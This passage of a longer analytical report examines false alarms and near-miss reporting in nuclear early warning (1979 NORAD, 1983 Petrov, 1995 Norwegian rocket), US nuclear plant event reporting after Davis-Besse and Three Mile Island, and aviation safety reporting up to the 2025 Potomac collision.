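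The US reply took three weeks. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, argued in a memo of 16 November 1979 that false alerts were not rare and that Americans would also worry if a Soviet false alert had sent a dozen planes into the air. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and drafted an alternative that accepted Brezhnev's concern as understandable and explained that the safeguards had worked. According to the National Security Archive, Vance had already approved a harsher version by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December, a State Department official delivered a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". The Soviets answered that they had acted out of "profound and natural concern".

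Brezhnev seems to have been right that nobody told the President or the defence secretary during the alert. Senator Hart asked NORAD about this that December, and its officers explained that they had thought almost from the start that the alert was very probably false. That explanation might have reassured Brezhnev more than the reply he received.

US officials were also thinking of their NATO allies, whose ministers were due to decide in December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Europe. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) instructed diplomats to brief the allies before Moscow got its answer, because the Soviets might use the alert to cast doubt on US control of nuclear weapons. Even the allies got an incomplete account. The telegram mentions the fighters but not the President's airborne command post, and it attributes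 the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert that, according to Sagan, had not happened.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Four years later the Soviet Union had its own serious false alarm and told nobody outside the country. Its new satellite system, Oko, had entered service in December 1982. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites looked at the edge of the Earth from a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Sun, a satellite and the US missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The computer reported one missile launch and, within minutes, several more.

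Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the next command post that he judged the alarm false. He later explained that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew the system was new and had raised false alarms before.

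Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. But Podvig believes the system had already sent the alarm automatically to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly. Even if the leadership had believed the alarm, Soviet procedure called first for a *preliminary command*, which connected the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's version seems more convincing because it accounts for the whole chain of command, but he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, since almost no documents are available.

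Petrov's commander, Yuri Votintsev, praised him at first. Investigators then pressed Petrov about why he had not immediately written down what was happening, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision. He thought that rewarding him would have meant blaming someone for the fault, probably the influential scientists who designed the system.

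The investigators had reason to object, because Petrov failed to record what happened in the minutes they most needed to know about. But reprimanding him was a poor way to get better logs. Other officers learned from it that an alarm could damage their careers even if they handled it correctly, and taking notes during an alarm would have distracted from judging whether it was real.

An internal commission that reported to the defence minister concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, and programmers changed the software. According to Forden, the Soviet Union also appears to have launched satellites into a different orbit to get a second view of the missile fields. Secrecy did not prevent this repair, but it kept everyone else from learning of the event until the early 1990s. Podvig dates Votintsev's published account to 1993. The AI Incident Database, a public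 collection of reports on failures of automated systems, now lists the alarm as an incident.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket towards the North Pole from Andøya in Norway. It was much larger than anything previously launched there and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar near Olenegorsk detected it. According to Forden, its flight looked to the radar technicians like that of a missile launched from a US submarine to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

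Norway had given notice of the launch and the areas ships should avoid. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the notice never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the warning system's command centre either. Norway later changed its procedure. The Russian news agency Interfax made matters worse by reporting that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

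The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal that connects the president with military leaders in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues' model counts this alarm as one that reached a leader, but Podvig doubts that it did. No impartial source who knows the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the alarm, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. If Podvig is right, the model's only case of how a leader responds to an alarm is invalid.

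### The exchange centre that never opened

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together with launch data from both countries. It never opened. The two governments could not settle who would pay taxes on American equipment and who would be liable for accidents, and the project lost support as relations worsened.

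Forden had doubted that it would be useful anyway, arguing that Russia would never trust the United States to pass on evidence of an American attack. This objection is weaker against advance notice of launches, as a made-up example shows. Suppose Russian officers see an unexplained track and think there is a 1% chance that it is an attack. If the United States would deny an attack in 95% of innocent cases and 90% of real ones, a denial lowers the chance only to 0.95%. Now suppose the United States had announced the time, place and direction of a research launch a week earlier, and the track matches. To match the notice, an attacker would have to make the attack look like the announced flight. If 95% of innocent tracks but only 5% of attacks would match, the chance falls to about 0.05%.

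Advance notice of a launch can therefore be worth much more than reassurance during an alert. Forden reports that US defence officials admitted that in 1995 the centre would only have helped to pass on the launch notice. But on Podvig's account, the problem was that the notice didn't reach the right people. The centre might have solved that problem if its Russian staff had had a faster way to reach the radar crews than the one that failed.

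### India's missile in March 2022

India gave Pakistan no warning when it accidentally fired a missile on 9 March 2022. The unarmed missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, but nobody was hurt. Pakistan's armed forces publicly described the flight on 10 March, and India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch only on 11 March. The ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the event deeply regrettable. That August, the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for not following standard procedure.

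Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had waited until Pakistan announced the incident. The two countries had a military hotline and a 2005 agreement to give notice of planned ballistic missile tests, but analysts identified India's missile as a BrahMos, which is a cruise missile. In 1976, Washington and Moscow had written a message, ATOM 444, for almost exactly this situation. A message of that kind might not have arrived before the missile, which was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, but it could have kept Pakistani officers from treating the crash as the start of something larger.

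### Whether to tell a rival

The main argument for telling a rival about a false alarm is that the rival may see the response without knowing the cause. In June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect American alert measures and begin their own. One official, quoted by the National Security Archive, said only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as his own. Knowing more about each other's procedures would have helped. Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, but Podvig writes that they never tried to explain this to Washington. He adds that the Americans might not have believed them, since they had doubted Moscow's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

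Military planners can reasonably object that a detailed notice would reveal weaknesses. An enemy who knew which alignment of the Sun confused Oko could time an attack so that officers dismissed the warning. Leaving out the cause, which the coded messages allow, avoids much of this problem. But the number of notices is also revealing. If the United States had reported every missile display conference on a possible threat in 1979, it would have sent about three messages every two weeks, giving Moscow a good picture of the system's error rate and probably teaching its officers to ignore the messages. If it had reported only threat assessment conferences, it would have sent two messages that year.

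Disclosure might also weaken deterrence, which depends on the rival believing that the forces will work. Harold Brown worried about this in 1980. It is less of a concern for the November 1979 alert, because Moscow learned of it from the press anyway, but it still applies to smaller events that stayed secret, such as the display of 28 May 1980.

Timing is harder to settle. Sending a message during an alert reveals that the sender's command posts may be confused, which an officer would least want a possible attacker to know, but waiting until the next day is too late to stop a misreading. A workable compromise might be to immediately explain any action the rival can see, such as aircraft taking off, and discuss the cause after the alert ends.

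### Channels in 2026

The 1971 agreement has no end date, and the 1976 protocol lasts as long as the agreement does. Under a separate 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia must notify each other, through centres in both capitals, at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. None of these duties depended on New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026. When Russia suspended that treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Russia and China extended a similar arrangement for ten years in 2020. India and Pakistan still had their military hotline in May 2025, when officers used it to arrange a ceasefire.

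Planned launches are the easiest events to announce, because doing so reveals little and doesn't require admitting a mistake. False alarms may matter more now than they did in 1983. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed for a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, before anything explodes, although Podvig cautions that this may not be the preferred option. It is much harder to tell whether either side uses the hotline to report false alarms. According to the Department of Defense, as of 1977 former presidents had released information only about the hotline's use during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war.

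## Event reports at US nuclear power plants

Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at both the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and the operators misread the state of the reactor, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later almost the same sequence of events melted about half the core of Three Mile Island's second reactor. By then, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had written down what the operators should have done, but the company had not sent their advice to any power plant.

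### The warning from Davis-Besse

In both reactors, pumps drive water through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The water then passes through steam generators, where a separate supply of feedwater removes the heat. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on top opens if the pressure climbs too high. The operators had no gauge for the water level over the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser. This works as long as there is no steam elsewhere in the system.

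On 24 September 1977, a false alarm at Davis-Besse led to a loss of reactor water. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a system for detecting broken steam and feedwater pipes half-tripped for no reason and closed a feedwater valve. One steam generator lost its water, so the reactor's water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open. The crew shut the reactor down, but within six minutes its water had reached boiling point. Steam forming in the pipes pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the pressuriser's gauge rose to its maximum while the reactor was losing water.

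Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the loss. The operators switched them off because they had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill up. They took 20 to 25 minutes to realise that the relief valve was open and to close a second valve in the same line. The fuel survived because the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so its core was giving off little heat.

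The plant's owner, Toledo Edison, sent a written event report and a supplement to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The NRC's summary lists five steps in the failure sequence, and the decision to switch off the pumps is not one of them.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, did notice that decision, and on 1 November 1977 he wrote a memo proposing that the company tell its customers when to leave the pumps running. A colleague replied that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, sent a memo about the matter to the company's licensing manager. A staff report to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reproduces Dunn's memo. He wanted operators to stop the pumps only when a second, low-pressure set of pumps had been delivering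 more water for ten minutes, or when the reactor's pressure and temperature were back to normal. He called the issue "a very serious matter" and sent copies of the memo to ten colleagues.

The advice then stalled because other engineers reasonably worried that pumps left running would fill the whole system with water and damage it. In August 1978 one of them raised this with Bruce Karrasch, a manager who had received a copy of Dunn's memo, but Karrasch had still not settled the question by March 1979. The NRC was also slow to respond. James Creswell, one of its inspectors, raised concerns about Davis-Besse for months before he got a meeting with two commissioners on 22 March 1979.

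The accident at Three Mile Island began six days later. The reactor was at 97% power when it lost its feedwater. The relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators saw the pressuriser filling and cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours. Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defends the operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

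By July, newspapers were reporting that Babcock & Wilcox's analyses might have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. NRC staff examined this claim in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. It is plausible, because Dunn's two conditions would have ruled out what the operators did. Sandman's warning about hindsight applies, since plants were sending the NRC well over a thousand event reports a year and few of them came before an accident. Still, the engineers had noticed this event and understood it, but no one had the duty to answer Kelly's question by a fixed date and send the answer to every plant with the same reactor.

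### The telephone call and the written report

In February 1980 the NRC began requiring plants to report 12 types of significant event within an hour. It has since revised the list three times, dropping some categories and allowing more time for others. According to an NRC training chapter, the reporting rules are meant to help with emergencies and to feed operating experience back into the plants. Telephone calls mainly serve the first purpose, and written reports the second.

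The call goes to the NRC's operations centre, usually over a dedicated line. Section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets these deadlines as of July 2026.

| Deadline | Main events |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A declared emergency, or a deliberate departure from the plant's operating limits to protect the public |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned trip of a running reactor; emergency cooling water entering the reactor on a valid signal; an event that leads to a press release or a notice to another agency |
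| 8 hours | A seriously degraded safety barrier; a valid start of a safety system; a condition that could have prevented a safety function; a contaminated person going to hospital; a major loss of emergency communications or control-room displays |

After the first call, the plant must immediately report any worsening of its condition and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". In the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, for example, operators did not understand the plant's behavior for most of the first 20 minutes.

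The NRC publishes the calls on its website, along with notices from equipment suppliers, who must report safety defects under a separate rule. *Event Reports* (2013) includes an update to a notice from GE Hitachi, a reactor manufacturer whose customer guidance on control blades had left out the effects of earthquakes. Kelly had wanted something much like this, with a manufacturer correcting its advice where every owner could read it.

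The written version is the *licensee event report*, which section 50.73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Licensee event report system*, requires within 60 days of discovery. It must be clear to a reader who knows nuclear plants but not this one. The report must describe what was running before the event, give the times, explain each failure and human error as far as possible, and name the manufacturer and model of every part that failed. It must also list the backup equipment that was available, the steps planned to prevent a repeat, and any known similar events at the same plant. The NRC publishes these reports too.

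Some of the triggers cover near misses. A plant must report any single cause that disables two independent channels of the same safety system, even if nobody needed the system at the time. Without this rule, a plant might record such a problem as two unrelated repairs, as could happen with the steam hose that causes false readings in both gas detectors. But a plant need not report the failure of a single component if a working backup in the same system could have done the job. The plant records such failures in its internal list of problems, which can grow by thousands of entries a year. NRC inspectors sample the list, but the public does not normally see it.

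### Safety systems that start for no reason

The NRC calls the start of a safety system *valid* if the plant's actual condition required it or an operator started it on purpose. Otherwise the start is *invalid*. For example, a technician might bump a cabinet and set off an emergency pump, or a failed sensor might start the pump by indicating low pressure when the pressure is normal. Invalid starts are false alarms that also set equipment running, and plants must report most of them.

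| Invalid start | Prompt call | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Trip of a running reactor | Within 4 hours | Written report within 60 days |
| Another listed system, such as emergency pumps or diesel generators | None | Written report or a telephone call within 60 days |
| A system properly out of service, or one that had already done its job | None | None |

It makes sense to treat reactor trips strictly, because shutting down a running reactor disturbs the whole plant and requires other equipment to work, whether or not the shutdown was needed. A pump that starts by mistake and runs for a minute is usually harmless, so the NRC does not need a report the same day. Still, the 1977 false alarm at Davis-Besse came from a pipe-break detection system, and a closed feedwater valve was enough to start the sequence of events.

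The rule requires plants to report false signals from inside their own equipment as well as real disturbances. If NORAD had followed a similar rule in the 1970s, it would have had the count that Hart and Goldwater could not find. Section 50.73 covers only nine groups of systems, however, so a false alarm in the control room that starts none of them stays in the plant's own records. A plant that reports by telephone also does not have to give the cause or the model number, which another plant would need to check its own equipment.

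New reactors will have much the same reporting rules. Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules for future plants, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC. Its *Licensee event report system* section in the Code of Federal Regulations keeps the 60-day deadline and the telephone option.

### Estimating how close an event came

In July 1979 Congressman Morris Udall asked the NRC's expert advisers what probability analysts would have given the Davis-Besse sequence before it happened. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) replied the following February. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor* programme, which began in 1979, analysts instead start with an event that has already happened and estimate how likely it was to end in core damage.

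For an event such as a reactor trip, they calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, which is the probability of core damage given the failures that occurred:

CCDP = P(core damage | observed failures)

They give every observed failure a probability of 1. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary probability of failing, because it might not work next time. A good outcome therefore doesn't lower the estimated risk of an event. This usefully corrects the habit Dillon and Tinsley found in people who judge near misses, who let a good outcome lower their estimate of the risk.

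An *event tree* sets out the possible paths. Suppose a relief valve sticks open at an imaginary plant. The operators have a 10% chance of failing to close a second valve in time to stop the leak. The emergency pumps have a 0.1% chance of not starting, and the operators have a 1% chance of wrongly switching them off, so the chance that the pumps don't run is about 1.1%. The core is damaged only if the leak continues and the pumps don't run.

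| Leak closed in time? | Emergency pumps keep running? | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.9) | Either | Core safe | 0.9 |
| No (0.1) | Yes (0.989) | Core safe | 0.0989 |
| No (0.1) | No (0.011) | Core damage | 0.0011 |

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a *significant precursor* if it is at least one in a thousand. At 1.1 in a thousand, this event would narrowly qualify as significant.

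The table assumes that the two human errors are independent, but Davis-Besse shows why they may not be. Operators who have not noticed the leak will probably also misread the pressuriser level, which would lead them to switch off the pumps. If that raises the chance of switching them off from 1% to 50%, the probability of core damage rises to about 5%. Changing this one judgement about the operators raises the result by a factor of 45, with the same equipment.

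Analysts estimate how much an unnoticed fault increased risk over the time it lasted. If a broken pump raises the rate of core damage from 1 to 5 in 100,000 a year and stays broken for three months, the added risk is 4 in 100,000 a year times a quarter of a year, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the precursor threshold, even though the fault caused no visible event.

In the first large study, published in 1982, Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. The programme found roughly ten a year in the 2010s, and no significant ones from 2003 into the early 2020s. The closest was in August 2020, when a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid and forced it to rely on its diesel generators. Analysts put the chance of core damage at about 8 in 10,000.

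The sizes of the precursors matter more than how many there are. Suppose 100 reactors have one event like Duane Arnold's in a year and ten smaller ones at one in 100,000 each. The probabilities add up to 9 in 10,000, and the large event accounts for 89% of the total. If the ten small events disappeared the following year, the count would fall from 11 to 1, but the estimated risk would fall by only 11%.

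The precursor method gives analysts a separate estimate of how often a near miss becomes an accident, which the chemical plant didn't have for its 60 stopped leaks. But the estimate depends on component data, human-error figures and a model of the plant, and analysts can only assess events and faults that someone has found.

### The hole in the reactor head

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, at most about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the reactor's pressure. The precursor analysts took more than two years to estimate the increase in core damage probability at about 6 in 1,000, which is well above the threshold for a significant precursor.

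The corrosion had probably been going on for years. Rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters on radiation monitors inside the containment building, until staff had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. Photographs from an inspection in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. Staff recorded these signs, but they treated the filters as a maintenance nuisance and did not trace the deposits to their source. None of it looked like a reportable event, and because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, no report on the hole was due until someone found it.

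In 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which also had Babcock & Wilcox reactors, found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles. The NRC warned other plants that August and asked the most vulnerable to inspect theirs by the end of the year, so this time a warning did reach plants of the same design. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, asked for a delay, and the NRC let it run the reactor until mid-February. The inspection prompted by the warning then found the hole. A reporting system that relies on the operator's own account is least reliable when the operator has a reason to avoid a shutdown. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that its employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

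### Confidential exchange between operators

US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, largely to stop another warning from getting lost. Its staff collect event reports from the plants, look for patterns and send the lessons to all members. They also visit and grade plants, and the grades affect insurance premiums. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, does similar work internationally. Both organizations keep their event reports and plant reviews confidential.

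INPO gave some of its reports to the NRC on the condition that the agency not publish them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for access, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports. The judges reasoned that companies would share less with the government if it published what they had volunteered.

National regulators have a third channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Countries choose which events to submit. Only participants can read the full reports, but the two agencies publish summaries every few years. The public gets a simpler account through the IAEA's seven-level event scale, on which Three Mile Island rates 5 and the hole at Davis-Besse rates 3.

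| System | Who must or may report | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | US plants must report listed events | Anyone |
| INPO and WANO | Member operators, as a condition of membership | Members, and others by agreement |
| IAEA | National regulators, voluntarily | Participating countries; summaries are public |

Operators can use the private systems to share minor events and frank criticism that they would not put in a public document. But outsiders cannot check whether members act on the reports. The hole at Davis-Besse grew for years while the plant belonged to INPO and was subject to the NRC's rules, so neither kind of reporting is a substitute for inspecting the equipment.

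### Proposals to cut the telephone calls

In August 2018 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate calls about any event short of an emergency. When the agency asked for comments, industry groups agreed that ending the calls would not harm their organisations, according to the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). Other commenters suggested keeping the calls about events that have no matching written report, so the public would still hear about them.

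The NRC's staff drafted a narrower change. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* lists six calls for removal:

- emergency cooling water entering the reactor on a valid signal
- press releases and notices to other agencies
- valid starts of safety systems
- conditions that could have prevented a safety function
- contaminated people going to hospital
- major losses of emergency communications or displays

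Plants would still have to call the NRC within four hours when a running reactor trips, so the NRC would learn of a repeat of the 1977 event the same day. Plants would also still have to file a written report on valid starts and threatened safety functions, but the public might wait 60 days for it. Section 50.73 has no direct equivalent of the hospital, press-release and communications calls, so some of the events that prompt them might never appear in a federal report.

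The savings are small. The analysts expect plants to save about 4 million dollars in operating costs over their remaining lifetimes, or roughly 42,000 dollars for each of the country's 94 or so reactors, and the NRC to save about 5 million. They list "improvement in knowledge" among the things the change would not affect, which is fair for events that still need a written report but harder to defend for the others. Connecticut and Vermont told the NRC that they might require the calls themselves. The NRC's *Alternate View from a Staff Member on the Proposed Rule*, a dissent by one employee, covers four of the six removals, including those of reports on safety-system starts and lost communications.

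In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, and the agency folded the earlier draft into a much larger rule. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final version for 23 November 2026, but the agency did not announce the proposal until 11 September, and it allowed 30 days for comments after publication. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists updated requirements for nonemergency events among the proposal's aims, along with changes to defect reporting and less routine reporting and record-keeping. The earlier draft indicates what the larger rule might remove, but the two may differ.

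The NRC is also reducing the inspections that check what plants report. In 2026 its commissioners approved changes that cut safety inspection resources by about 38%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. This may matter more than the reduction in telephone calls, because plants must still report most of the same events in writing within 60 days. Inspectors, however, are among the few outsiders who can find a problem that a plant has recorded as routine maintenance.

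## Confidential reports and flight data in aviation

As at Davis-Besse, an earlier warning was lost before the crash of TWA Flight 514. On 1 December 1974, the flight was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The pilots misunderstood their clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was allowed. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, then found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

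The United crew realised how close they had come only after landing, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They told their company, which had recently begun taking anonymous reports, and United warned its other pilots. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also heard about the event, according to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), a newsletter of the reporting system that NASA later set up. But there was no accepted way to quickly warn pilots at every other airline.

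### Why the reports go to NASA

In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme and promised not to punish the people who used it. Few pilots were likely to rely on that promise, because the FAA also writes the flying rules and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. A pilot who reported misreading a clearance would have been admitting the mistake to the agency that could ground him.

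That August, the FAA arranged for NASA to collect and analyse the reports instead. NASA had researchers who studied human error in flying but no power over anyone's licence. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA runs it and protects the reporters' names.

### What happens to a report

Anyone involved in a flight can send NASA a report. According to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of them, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, flight attendants 15% and air traffic controllers 3%.

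The FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46F sets the terms of the immunity. Someone who has broken a flying rule must send the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it. NASA sends back a date-stamped slip with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. The FAA then waives any fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident.
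- It did not show that the person was unqualified to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

The United crew would probably have qualified for immunity, but a pilot who flew drunk would not. The immunity covers only the penalty. If the FAA learns of the event from radar or another pilot, it can still put a violation on the person's record, but it cannot use the NASA report as evidence. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with names attached.

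Analysts with aviation experience first screen the reports for urgent hazards. They then combine reports of the same event, remove anything that could identify the reporter and add codes that make the reports searchable. By June 1996 NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality. Many of the edited reports go into a public database that dates back to 1988.

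NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends an alert message to an organisation that can. In February 2026 it sent 36 alerts, including 13 about airports. Some alerts concern false alarms, such as one in 1996 about needless ground-proximity warnings near a California airport.

The number of alerts has grown much more slowly than the number of reports. The system issued about one alert for every 135 reports in its first 20 years and about one for every 350 since then. Overall, it has issued more than 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports. Reporters may now be describing the same hazards more often, or analysts may have less time for each report, but these totals are not enough to tell which.

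### What voluntary reports cannot measure

A fall in the number of reports is hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter operators, received fewer reports as 2025 went on. It told AIN (2025), an aviation news service, that safety might have improved or that fewer employees might be taking part. AIN found the second explanation more likely because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. But in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation treated the decline as an encouraging sign and promised to watch for "reporting fatigue".

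Even a steady number of reports would not show how often such events happen, since nobody knows how many go unreported. NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. People can report only what they notice, and the United crew did not know during their flight that they had almost hit a mountain.

### Records that need no reporter

In *flight data monitoring*, an airline downloads data from its aircraft's recorders after routine flights. Software searches the data for moments when an aircraft exceeded a set limit, for example by descending too fast near the ground, and analysts look for patterns. This can reveal events that the pilots didn't notice or chose not to report.

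The recorders also store alerts from the *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging signals with their transponders. It gives two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* announces "Traffic, traffic" and prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. A *resolution advisory* tells them to climb or descend, and airlines train them to follow it even if a controller has instructed otherwise.

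TCAS often issues resolution advisories during normal flights, including when the pilots can already see each other. To limit these nuisance alerts, its designers blocked resolution advisories close to the ground, below 900 feet for a descending aircraft. As a result, there are also no resolution advisories to record at the heights where aircraft converge on a runway. Traffic advisories continue lower down, but recorders capture them on only about 42% of flights, compared with nearly 100% for resolution advisories.

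Since 2007, airlines and other operators have pooled such data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). In 2024 the programme had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and held recorder data from more than 32 million flights. The FAA oversees it, and a contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details before analysing the data. Participants can compare themselves with the rest of the industry without exposing their own records to competitors.

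### The collision of 29 January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. PSA Airlines operated the jet for American Airlines. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the accident and the records that preceded it.

The helicopter was flying down Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum height of 200 feet. The jet was descending across the river to runway 33. Even at 200 feet and directly over the bank, a helicopter would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path, and closer if it strayed over the water. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter was probably reading about 100 feet too low, so its pilots would have thought they were under the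 limit.

About 20 seconds before the collision, automated systems sounded a conflict alert in the tower and gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory. The advisory did not show them where to look, and the jet was too low for them to get a resolution advisory. In the tower, one controller was handling both airliners and helicopters. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocked part of the instruction. The instructor pilot answered that he had the jet in sight, although he was probably looking at another aircraft.

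Lowering the altitude cut-off might have saved them. In simulations of the same flight, a newer collision-avoidance system that could give instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The NTSB asked the FAA to study this change before requiring it, since a lower cut-off could bring back the nuisance alerts. The owners of the gas detector faced the same trade-off, although newer software may reduce both false alarms and missed warnings.

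### How many near misses there had been

In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said there had been 15,214 close encounters between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. The final report confirms the figure. ASIAS analysts got it by searching radar data for aircraft less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. These were not all near misses, and many of the helicopter pilots may have been watching the airliner and safely keeping clear.

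In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, or about one encounter for every 11,000 takeoffs and landings. The NTSB's table gives the rate as 0.004% of operations, but the correct figure from its own totals is 0.009%. In a separate count, airline pilots also filed 85 reports about close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024.

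The records covered different periods, so the table gives yearly averages.

| Record | Events near the airport | Average per year | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | About 4,700 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar | Within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | 26 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Airliners' recorders | Traffic advisories caused by helicopters | 1,332 | Each airline, ASIAS |
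| Airliners' recorders | Resolution advisories caused by helicopters | 20 | Each airline, ASIAS |
| Airline pilots' reports | Close calls with helicopters | 18 | Each airline, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 8 | FAA, ASIAS |
| NASA's reporting system | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 1 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Any near miss | 0 | Army |

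Another count, from a separate FAA system, is 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes between January 2018 and February 2025. Jana Price, who led the NTSB group that examined the data, told the board that the early estimates conflicted with later ones (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it could not easily compare Washington with other airports or one year with the next.

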